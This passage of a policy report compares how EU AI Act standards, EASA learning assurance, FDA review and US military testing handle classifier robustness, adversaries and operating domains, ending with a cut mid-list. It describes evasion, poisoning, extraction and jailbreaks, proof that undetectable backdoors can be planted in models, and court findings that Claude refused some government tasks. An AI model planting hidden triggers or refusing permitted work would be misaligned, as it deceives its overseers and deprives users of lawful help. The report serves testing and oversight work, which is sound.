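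A company that follows the listed standard is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. It can use another method, but must prove that it is good enough. If suitable standards aren't available, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which have a similar legal effect.

In early December 2026 the main standards stood as follows.

| Subject | Document | Progress |
|---|---|---|
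| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and listed in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft dated May 2026, submitted for enquiry |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Accuracy | EN 18229, Part 4 | Project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | EN 18229, Part 5 | Project opened on 4 August 2026 |

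Formally, the work on robustness has gone backwards. In February, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European trade union confederation, described a joint draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, as nearly ready to go to the Commission before its enquiry. By July, Part 2 of the series had become a standard on transparency, and the list of major projects in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, had no part on robustness. A month later DIN, the German standards body, opened a separate robustness project, recorded in its *AI trustworthiness framework*. Another DIN entry gives the same starting date for a project on accuracy. The committee can presumably reuse much of the earlier text.

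The change has already made some guidance out of date. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers companies a non-binding guide to robustness while they wait for the standards. The guide lists prEN 18229-2 as a main technical reference, but that number now refers to the project on transparency.

The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is much further along. It covers how to identify threats, choose protections, test them and set acceptance criteria. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical file. This is sensible in a field where defenses are immature, but it leaves the provider some of the discretion the standard was supposed to narrow.

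Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. No comparable rule exists for robustness to chance errors and changing conditions. The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

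The only AI Act standard with legal effect so far, EN 18286, covers quality management, or how a company organizes its work. The Commission announced its listing on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. A company can fully comply with the standard and still sell a classifier that fails in fog, although it should have a procedure for detecting such failures.

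The quality management standard also gives some idea of how long the rest might take. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that its enquiry would begin within weeks, and that drafts with a positive enquiry could skip the usual final vote, with comments held for the next version. The quality management draft failed its enquiry and attracted 1,288 comments, but the committee revised and published it by July. Getting from enquiry to the Official Journal took about a year. At the same pace, the robustness draft would have to enter enquiry almost immediately to be ready for December 2027.

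The standards process draws complaints about secrecy as well as speed. ETUC notes that all ongoing standardization projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, although the standards will in practice determine what "appropriate" means. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho took up the issue in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

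### Why the dates moved

The EU originally planned to apply the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The EU said that standards, common specifications and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities. It concluded that keeping the original schedule would raise companies' costs without justification.

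The Commission had proposed a more flexible start date, according to the European Parliament's briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support was available, and no later than the present dates. Two telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place, while the technology association CCIA Europe wanted fixed dates. The final law has fixed dates, so companies can plan, but the duties will apply even if the robustness standard is not ready.

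The European consumer organization BEUC objected to the delay, and civil society groups and trade unions had called for a halt to any reopening of the Act. Critics also disputed the Commission's view that the changes were technical enough not to need a separate impact assessment. The Commission estimates that the new timetable saves businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but that figure excludes what people might lose from another 12 or 16 months without the protections.

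If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The substation classifier could therefore stay on sale for years after December 2027 with no conformity assessment under the Act. This gives companies a reason to sell early, and perhaps to delay improvements that would count as significant changes.

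### Learning assurance in civil aviation

Civil aviation is stricter because a manufacturer can't put a new safety-related aircraft system into service on its own declaration alone. EASA reviews the plans and evidence during development, before it approves the design. The AI Act leaves this arrangement in place. When the Commission writes aviation rules, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account without interfering with existing approval procedures.

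Developers of ordinary aviation software follow a V-shaped process. They break the requirements down into a design and then into code, and then test back up through the same levels to the original requirements. This lets them trace each piece of code to the requirement it serves. They can't do the same with a neural network, because no engineer can identify which parameters recognize a runway in rain.

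EASA's solution is learning assurance, a set of planned steps for showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will work on new data. EASA explored the idea with the Swiss company Daedalean in 2020 and developed it further in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The process is W-shaped because the developer verifies the trained model once and then verifies it again after converting it to run on the aircraft. For a camera system that finds the runway for a pilot, it works roughly as follows:

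1. Engineers write requirements for the system and specify its operational design domain, such as the runways, weather and light it must handle.
2. They collect and label pictures, check that these cover the domain, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the model and the training method, and then train it.
4. They check the trained model's performance on the test pictures, along with its stability and robustness. This completes the first V.
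5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, for example by storing its parameters with less precision.
6. They test the converted model on that computer.
7. They verify the data and learning steps independently and check the result against the original requirements, which completes the second V.

Developers also have to give evidence that the model generalizes, meaning that its test results will hold for pictures it hasn't seen. If a model's true error rate is *p*, the probability that it makes no errors on *n* independent pictures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 pictures, this is 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. So if the runway finder gets all 3,000 right, its developers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The calculation assumes that the pictures are a random sample of the conditions in which the system will fly,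 so 3,000 frames from the same sunny approach would be much weaker evidence.

Learning assurance calls for much more specific evidence than Article 15. It specifies what developers should check at each stage and ties robustness to a written operating domain, so a reviewer can ask why the data includes no pictures of wet runways at dusk. Like Article 15, it sets no universal robustness score, and the required performance still depends on the function and the consequences of failure. The concept paper mainly covers models that stop learning before approval.

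The standards organizations EUROCAE and SAE are turning this approach into an aviation standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The first version focuses on models trained before installation. The standard was still a draft in November 2025, when EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI. Until EASA accepts a final standard, each applicant must agree with the agency on how to show compliance.

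### FDA review of medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices with AI before sale. The company normally runs the studies, and FDA staff examine the evidence. How much evidence they expect depends on the device's risk and on whether a similar device is already on the market.

Most AI medical devices go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety or effectiveness questions, and the data must show that it is at least as safe and effective as the existing device. A new device of low or moderate risk with no suitable predecessor can take the De Novo route. The highest-risk devices generally need premarket approval, which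 requires the company to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly.

IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, went through the De Novo route in 2018. The supporting trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites (Abràmoff et al., 2018). Before the trial, the researchers set minimum targets of 85 percent for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the system identifies) and 82.5 percent for specificity (the share of patients without it whom the system clears). The system achieved 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity. These targets are much more definite than "appropriate" accuracy. The trial also gave some evidence of robustness, because it took place in ordinary clinics with staff who had no experience of taking such photographs.

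When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new category of device with special controls that later devices of the same type, including those from competitors, must meet. For retinal software, these controls include clinical performance data and evidence that users can operate the device correctly. The FDA can therefore set requirements for one type of AI product without waiting for a general AI standard.

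In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of medical devices that use AI describe their model and data, keep test data independent of training data, and report performance across relevant patient groups, sites and equipment. Companies are not required to follow these recommendations, but those that ignore them can expect questions from reviewers. The agency can also approve some planned changes to a model in advance.

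The FDA can clear an AI device without seeing a trial like the one for IDx-DR. *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined public summaries for 130 AI devices and found that 126 had only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the evaluation. Ninety-three had no publicly reported testing at more than one site. Wu and colleagues also trained models to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays and found that performance dropped on patients from other hospitals. A hospital buying a cleared device therefore has good reason to test it on its own scans.

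## What each side assumes about adversaries

Nobody was trying to fool the X-ray models that did worse at other hospitals. When someone might try to fool a system, testers begin with a threat model, which states who could attack the system, what they know about it, which parts of it they can reach and what they want. A claim that a classifier "resists attack" means little without a threat model, because almost any classifier resists an attacker who has no knowledge of it or access to it, and none resists an attacker who can replace its software.

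The air force and the airport buy the same image classifier but face very different opponents. A burglar who wants to cross the airport fence unseen may know the make of the cameras and can choose his clothes and route, but he will probably get only a few attempts. The air force's enemy wants its trucks to go unreported for a whole war and can afford a laboratory. It can buy the airport version, test paint schemes against it for months, and read the military model's parameters from the computer of a drone it has shot down. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the parameters and can use them to calculate which changes to an image do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and watch the outputs.

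Most attacks on a model are forms of evasion, data poisoning or extraction. Evasion means altering a trained model's input so that the model gives a wrong answer. Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from. Extraction means getting information out of a model, such as details of its training data or enough of its behavior to build a copy.

### An enemy who adapts

Military testers assume that the enemy will attack. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's test manual for AI, live fire testing must include data poisoning, evasion, extraction, interrogation (querying a system to obtain information) and other "counter-AI techniques". Testers must also consider the expanded attack surface, meaning the extra points of attack created by a system's training data, model and sensors. The glossary also counts tampering with the validation and test data used to evaluate a model as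 poisoning. But it defines extraction as retrieving features from data, which is an ordinary use of AI rather than an attack, so a tester who took the definition literally would never check whether an enemy could copy the classifier.

The manual sets no minimum strength for these attacks. One program could have amateurs test evasion for an afternoon, another could have specialists with access to the model's parameters work on it for months, and both could truthfully report an evasion test. Officials reading the results therefore need the threat model as well as the score.

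The risk of capture is a good reason to assume a well-informed attacker, since some of the drones that fly over enemy territory will come down there. A cautious test team gives its attackers the classifier's parameters from the start, much as cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows how a cipher works. Keeping the parameters secret is extra protection if the classifier passes this test, but if it fails, the air force is relying on the enemy never recovering a working drone.

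A list of techniques covers only those its writers thought of, so operational tests can include an opposing force, a unit that plays the enemy and changes its methods when the first ones fail. A fixed set of pictures, such as the decoy images in the Airbus engineers' study, can't adapt in this way. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a robot that detected people. For six days, engineers refined its algorithm while marines walked around it. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. This is a single secondhand account, but it illustrates how little technical knowledge an evasion attack may need. An opposing force is still limited by its own side's understanding of the enemy it imitates.

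The Pentagon also tests systems against attackers before the operational stage. Its February 2026 manual on cyber developmental testing formalizes adversarial tests and extends the work on supply-chain risk, according to *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026). Testers have to measure both how well a system prevents attacks and how well it recovers from them, which makes sense only if some attacks will succeed.

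Congress added more in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the main provisions on AI security:

- **Section 1507** bars the Secretary of Defense from eliminating certain red teams (teams that play the attacker) that support operational tests, unless he provides Congress with a specified certification.
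- **Section 1512** requires a security policy for all the AI the Pentagon uses, covering risks such as data poisoning, counterfeit parts, unauthorized access and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its restrictions.
- **Section 1513** calls for physical and cybersecurity requirements in AI procurement.
- **Section 1532** bans AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers.
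- **Section 1533** creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including their security and how to test them.

The act's reference to jailbreaks partly fills a gap in the test manual, which excludes generative AI. Because of that exclusion, the manual's list of compulsory attacks does not apply to a program that buys a language model. But the act mostly orders officials to write policies, and a policy can mention jailbreaks without requiring a test that attempts them.

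### Attackers in civilian law

Civilian rules also address attackers. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the AI Act, Article 15(5) lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Where appropriate, a provider's security measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. This list is close to the Pentagon's. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 likewise has medical device makers consider poisoning, evasion and model theft. For face recognition, the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test for impostors. Testers present photographs or masks to the camera and report how many the system accepts as genuine.

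The larger difference is who decides what kind of attacker the system is tested against. At the Pentagon, testers outside the company help decide what the enemy can do, and they can try those attacks. Under internal control, the company that sells the substation classifier decides which attacks are relevant and how hard to try them, and it will have a shorter test and a better result if it assumes only an unskilled attacker.

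Article 15 also separates attacks, covered under cybersecurity, from chance faults, covered under robustness. Nolte and colleagues match the Act's "robustness" to what machine learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and its "cybersecurity" to adversarial robustness. Researchers treat both as parts of one subject, and the division creates practical difficulties.

It is a robustness failure if an electrician's reflective suit happens to hide him from the substation classifier. If a copper thief wears the same suit because he has read that it works, the failure is one of cybersecurity, although the two images may be identical. The law requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to the electrician's suit, while protection against the thief must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Because compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy the cybersecurity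 requirement, the only person responsible for checking the suit might be an assessor used to passwords and software updates. Kapusta and colleagues described a similar gap between a penetration-testing team and a safety board.

There is a reasonable case for the division, since only tests against attackers need a threat model, and different specialists usually do the two kinds of testing. It becomes a problem when each group assumes that the other has dealt with the suit. A provider can avoid this by giving both groups the same list of failures, whatever caused them.

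Civil aviation also separates failures from attacks. In a conventional aircraft safety analysis, engineers treat equipment failures as random. If two independent landing cameras each fail on one approach in 1,000, the chance that both fail together is 1 in 1,000,000. This calculation doesn't hold if one pattern on the ground causes both cameras to fail, because the failures are then not independent. Engineers control software errors through the development process rather than assigning software a random failure rate. Attacks come under separate security rules. EASA requires protection for large airplanes against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could affect safety. This would cover hacking into the camera system, but it may not cover a pattern that somebody paints beside a runway to confuse the camera, which is intentional and unauthorized but arguably not electronic.

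### What a mathematical proof covers

Neither a list of attacks nor an opposing force can show that no attack will work. A mathematical proof can, within limits. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a method that worked even for large image classifiers. It starts with a picture *x* and makes many copies, adding random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every value in each copy. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. If the classifier gives that label to a noisy copy with probability at least *p*, and *p* is more than one half, no change to the picture smaller than the certified radius

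*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the answer. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99 percent of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

The proof works because an attacker who changes the picture by *δ* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If *δ* is small compared with *σ*, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the winning label can't lose much support. In the worst case, its probability falls from *p* to

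Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ*),

which is above one half for as long as ‖*δ*‖ is less than *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Take *σ* = 0.5, on a scale where each color value runs from 0 to 1, and *p* = 0.99. The radius is then 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values, and a color picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. An attacker who changes them all equally can therefore change each by no more than

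1.16 / √150,528 = 0.003.

Ordinary image files divide the scale from 0 to 1 into 255 gray levels, so this is about three quarters of one level, which a person would not see.

A sticker covering 50 × 50 pixels affects 7,500 values, three for each pixel. Changing each value by 0.5 gives a change of size 0.5 × √7,500 ≈ 43, about 37 times the radius. With changes of 0.5 per value, the proof covers a change to one pixel but not to two, since changing two gives 0.5 × √6 ≈ 1.22, which exceeds the radius.

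A better classifier would help only a little, because the tester has to estimate *p* from a limited number of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues used 100,000). Even if all 100,000 received the same label, the tester could say with 99.9 percent confidence only that *p* is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9. More noise increases the radius but also makes the trucks harder to recognize. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method certified the correct label at a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent of the test pictures. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini et al., 2022) raised this to 71 percent by using a second model to remove the noise before classifying.

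Such a proof is stronger than any test result for changes within its radius. It holds even against an attacker who has the parameters and unlimited computing power, unless the tester has overestimated *p*, which is unlikely. But camouflage nets, decoys and snow usually change a picture by far more than 1.16, and poisoned training data can make the original label wrong. Other researchers have proved robustness to patches of limited size and to small rotations, but an enemy has no reason to stay within those limits either.

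Other tools analyze a network's arithmetic directly instead of sampling noisy copies. Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification is NP-complete for a common type of network, so the time needed can grow extremely fast with the network's size. The tools have improved much since then. Eight teams entered the sixth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in 2025, whose problems included image classifiers and aircraft collision avoidance. Most of the networks were tiny next to a large language model, and somebody still had to write down the property to prove. Writing it down is practical for "this small change must not alter the label", but nobody has a formula for "every picture of a camouflaged truck". In 2026 neither the Pentagon's test manual nor Article 15 required such a proof.

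### The supplier as a possible attacker

The discussion so far has assumed that the company that trained the model is honest. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying would reveal, even in a classifier that otherwise appears robust. An independent test dataset would not help, because testers would have to guess the signal. Testers with access to the parameters and training data have a better chance of finding the backdoor, but they could still miss it.

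European product law doesn't treat the supplier as an attacker. Article 15(5) of the AI Act concerns "unauthorised third parties", and the provider is not a third party to its own product. The Act deals with bad providers instead through legal responsibility, inspection of the technical file and the power to withdraw a product. American defense law allows for a hostile supplier. Besides the ban on AI from certain countries, two statutes let the Pentagon exclude a company as a supply-chain risk, and in 2026 it used both against Anthropic, an American company.

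US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The Pentagon's security agency had cleared the company for top-secret work after an 18-month investigation. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that one of the company's reasons was that it believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On 27 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the designation, and the formal papers followed within a week.

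Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain backdoors. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. In court, the government later narrowed its concern to "model poisoning", the risk that Anthropic would supply a subverted update. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government, argued more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential system.

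Anthropic replied that it had no access to a deployed model and could not alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asked it. A new version had to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each version before approving it. The company's restrictions on use were terms in a contract that it had discussed openly. At the appeal hearing, Anthropic's side argued that the government could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

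The two courts reached opposite results, partly because they were applying different statutes.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| View of the restrictions | An open position on contract terms, not covert sabotage | Support for finding a national-security risk |
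| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation for criticizing the government | Lawful exclusion for refusing an essential contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left only its distrust of the company as a reason for concern. The record also contained no explanation of why pre-deployment testing would miss hidden biases or drift.

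In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas gave more weight to the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude. He wrote that they had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users more than once, and that the dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. The evidence about refusals is debatable. Lin had found that in one episode, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

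Refusals and sabotage need different evidence. A test team can give Claude a large set of realistic military requests and count how many it refuses, much as it counts the trucks a detector misses. That test could miss a secret backdoor, but this is true for any supplier. Testing one version also gives limited assurance about the next. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Katsas said at the hearing in May that AI would be "totally different" three months later. This is a fair point about updates, but it supports retesting each new version more than it supports distrusting one company. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, said at the same hearing that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

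The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference in military procurement during an active conflict. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.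 The exclusion under section 4713 remains in force, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

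## What each side assumes about operating conditions

Snow can make a classifier fail even when the supplier hasn't tampered with it and no one is attacking it. Engineers therefore write down the conditions in which a system is meant to work and test it under those conditions. In civil aviation and automated driving, this specification is called the operational design domain. The term began with automated driving, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), and EASA adapted it for machine learning in aviation.

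In a paper for a 2026 meeting of aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that an AI system works "within its declared operational domain". That domain limits what a civil developer has to prove. A military buyer starts from the mission and also wants to know how the system behaves when conditions are worse than the developers planned for.

### Writing the domain and watching its edges

Under EASA's concept paper on machine learning, developers describe the operating conditions twice. They first write a concept of operations for the whole system, which covers its users, their tasks and the scenarios they will face, including some in which the AI does not perform properly. From this they derive the operational domain, which sets limits on conditions such as weather and geography. Some limits depend on others. For example, the permitted range of speeds might change with altitude. The developers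 then refine these conditions into an operational design domain for the component that contains the model. This second description is more detailed because it guides the choice of training data and the monitoring of inputs in service.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually concrete example of how operating conditions are defined. Helicopters have no onboard weight sensor, so operators use a deliberately pessimistic sum of airframe, crew, fuel and payload. Engineers from Airbus Helicopters and the French research center ONERA built a model that estimates the weight at takeoff from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power. It reads each parameter twice a second for 25 time steps. Its operational design domain is a minimum and maximum value for each parameter.

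The engineers may set these ranges narrower than the helicopter's own limits because they have too little data for some conditions or because the model performs badly in them. This is honest, but a developer can also improve a test result by narrowing the ranges, so a buyer should read the result and the ranges together.

Within the domain, the model's average error on unseen test data must be below 3 percent of the helicopter's maximum takeoff weight. The test set must also be large enough to give at least 99 percent confidence that the average error across the whole domain is within 5 percent of the measured one. If the model only just passes, its true average error should be no more than 3 × 1.05 = 3.15 percent. This limit depends on the test takeoffs being a fair sample of future ones. Airbus has good reason to assume they are, because it can use records from its helicopters in service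 around the world.

In flight, simple rules compare the inputs with their permitted ranges and mark the weight estimate as invalid if any fall outside. These rules can miss an unusual combination of values that are each permitted, so the design includes a second detector that learns what normal inputs look like from unlabeled data (unsupervised learning). ED-324, the draft aviation standard the engineers followed, does not yet cover unsupervised learning. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development.

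The two checks are necessary because the conditions engineers can describe differ from the data a model can handle. "Daylight, no rain" describes the weather clearly but doesn't determine which pixel values the camera will produce. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes the surrounding system responsible for passing the model only inputs that are inside its domain and consistent with the data its developers considered. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on getting from a description of the conditions to a description of the data.

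### Covering the domain with tests

EASA expects the test data to cover the whole domain with "the necessary level of completeness". According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), how to demonstrate this is still undetermined. The difficulty is the number of combinations of parameter values. Dividing each of the helicopter's 14 parameters into only ten bands would give 100 trillion combinations.

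Stefani and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, propose a method and try it on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divide the difference in altitude between the aircraft into 100 bands, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time until they are closest into 60. This makes

100 × 32 × 32 × 60 = 6,144,000

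combinations, even without counting the advice the system gave a moment earlier. The researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from previous work, so they could not have filled every combination even with one row each.

They therefore use a coarser grid, with the other aircraft's vertical speed in a single band, and remove combinations that cannot matter. For example, neither aircraft in the domain climbs or descends faster than 3,200 feet a minute, so together they can close at most 6,400 feet a minute, or about 107 feet a second. If they are 1,500 feet apart in altitude with five seconds left, they can close only about 533 feet and will not collide. Rules based on the physics of the encounter removed roughly 60 percent of the combinations. The method then lists the remaining combinations that have no data, so engineers can run those scenarios and check again.

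A combination counts as covered once it contains a single data point. This shows that the combination was tested, but not that the system gave the right advice or how often it would do so. Stefani and colleagues therefore treat coverage as necessary but not sufficient for correct behavior. The size of the bands also matters, because a fault confined to a small part of a wide band can go unnoticed.

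### The military operational space

Under the U.S. Department of Defense's test manual for AI, testers must "define the operational space" and gather evidence of how the system performs across all of it. This resembles a civil developer's coverage of a domain, with two practical differences. The test organizations belong to the buyer, so they can use war plans that the developer may never see. They must also plan for conditions that could push the system beyond its expected limits. They test such conditions with the out-of-distribution pictures in the independent test dataset and with simulations in which they can explore failures safely.

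The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends boundary testing, in which software searches a simulation for conditions where a system's behavior changes quickly. Suppose a drone's classifier finds 90 percent of trucks when visibility is five kilometers, 88 percent at three kilometers and 50 percent at two. Testers can then concentrate their expensive live flights between two and three kilometers, where performance drops sharply. A civil developer could limit the operating domain to visibility of at least three kilometers and have the system reject anything worse. An air force may have to fly at two kilometers anyway, so it needs to know how much worse the classifier performs there.

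The guidebook also recommends automatic domain randomization, in which software varies lighting, terrain, sensor noise and other conditions to produce far more scenarios than people could write by hand. People still choose which conditions to vary and by how much.

The two sides differ partly in emphasis. EASA also wants developers to consider scenarios in which the AI performs badly, and military testers also need limits because they can't test everything. But a civil approval can exclude conditions outside the domain, while military testers have to inform people who may end up in those conditions.

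### The civil process applied to two military systems

De Cacqueray and colleagues, the Airbus Defence and Space engineers who described the hypothetical target classifier, tried writing domains for military systems in a 2025 study. They applied the civil learning assurance process (the W-shaped sequence of planned checks on data, training and the finished model) to that classifier and to a hypothetical camera system for aerial refueling. The study covers requirements and data but gives no performance results, so it can show whether the process makes sense on paper but not whether it produces a robust system.

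In aerial refueling, a tanker aircraft passes fuel through a boom to another aircraft flying close to it. Airbus already has a certified automatic boom system, and the proposed model would help it find the receiving aircraft in the camera image. The requirements limit the model to F-15 and F-16 fighters, certain roll angles, flights over sea and desert, and clear and cloudy skies. The limit on sky conditions also becomes a data requirement.

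| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole system | Work in clear and cloudy sky |
| Component with the model | Work on cloudy mornings, sunny mornings, cloudy afternoons and sunny afternoons |
| Data | Each of these four lighting conditions makes up 25 percent of the training and validation sets and of the test sets for generalization and uncertainty |
| Labels | Record the lighting condition with each picture, and classify it by the picture's average brightness |

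This turns a vague phrase into something an engineer can count, but each stage adds assumptions. The four lighting conditions exclude a clear night, which "clear and cloudy sky" allows. Average brightness is also a questionable way to label the pictures, because it may not distinguish a sunny morning from a sunny afternoon, and pale desert under cloud could be as bright as dark sea in sunshine.

The percentages also don't control how weather and aircraft are combined. Another requirement is that 30 percent of the pictures should show only F-15s, 30 percent only F-16s, 30 percent both and 10 percent neither. In a set of 10,000 pictures, all 3,000 of those with only F-15s could be among the 5,000 sunny ones. The set would then meet both requirements with no picture of an F-15 alone under cloud. To prevent this, the engineers would need to set percentages for combinations or use a coverage check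 like the German one.

To be robust, the refueling model has to work with different types of cloud behind the aircraft and when the boom hides part or all of the aircraft. The existing real pictures don't cover the domain, so the engineers would supplement videos of test flights with synthetic pictures from a simulator.

The target classifier has a broader domain. Its data must be split equally among five environments (snow, forest, sea, mountains or rocks, and urban areas) and equally among day, night and the transition between them. The original system requirements included desert, but the data requirements give it no share. The engineers may have meant "mountains or rocks" to include it, and their examples are only illustrations. Still, an air force that asked for a classifier that works in the desert could receive one trained on no desert data, and the data would pass every later check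 against its requirements. A review that compares the component's requirements with the system's should catch this.

The shares of decoys, 10 percent in the general data and 40 percent in the robustness test data, are design choices. They do not predict how many decoys an enemy will use, which affects how to read the results. Suppose the classifier gets 2 percent of pictures wrong without decoys and 20 percent wrong with them. Its overall error rate would be:

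General test set: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 percent

Robustness test set: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2 percent

An enemy who puts decoys in 80 percent of scenes: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 20 = 16.4 percent

The separate rates with and without decoys are therefore more useful than either overall score. Testers can calculate them because the requirements call for a record of whether each picture contains a decoy. But the 20 percent applies only to the decoys in the test, and the enemy may build better ones.

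Although the civil process fits both systems, De Cacqueray and colleagues found that the domain is hard to define for military use. They thank the working group that is writing the civil standard, so they were probably well disposed toward the process, and their account of its difficulties is the more informative part. They give three main reasons:

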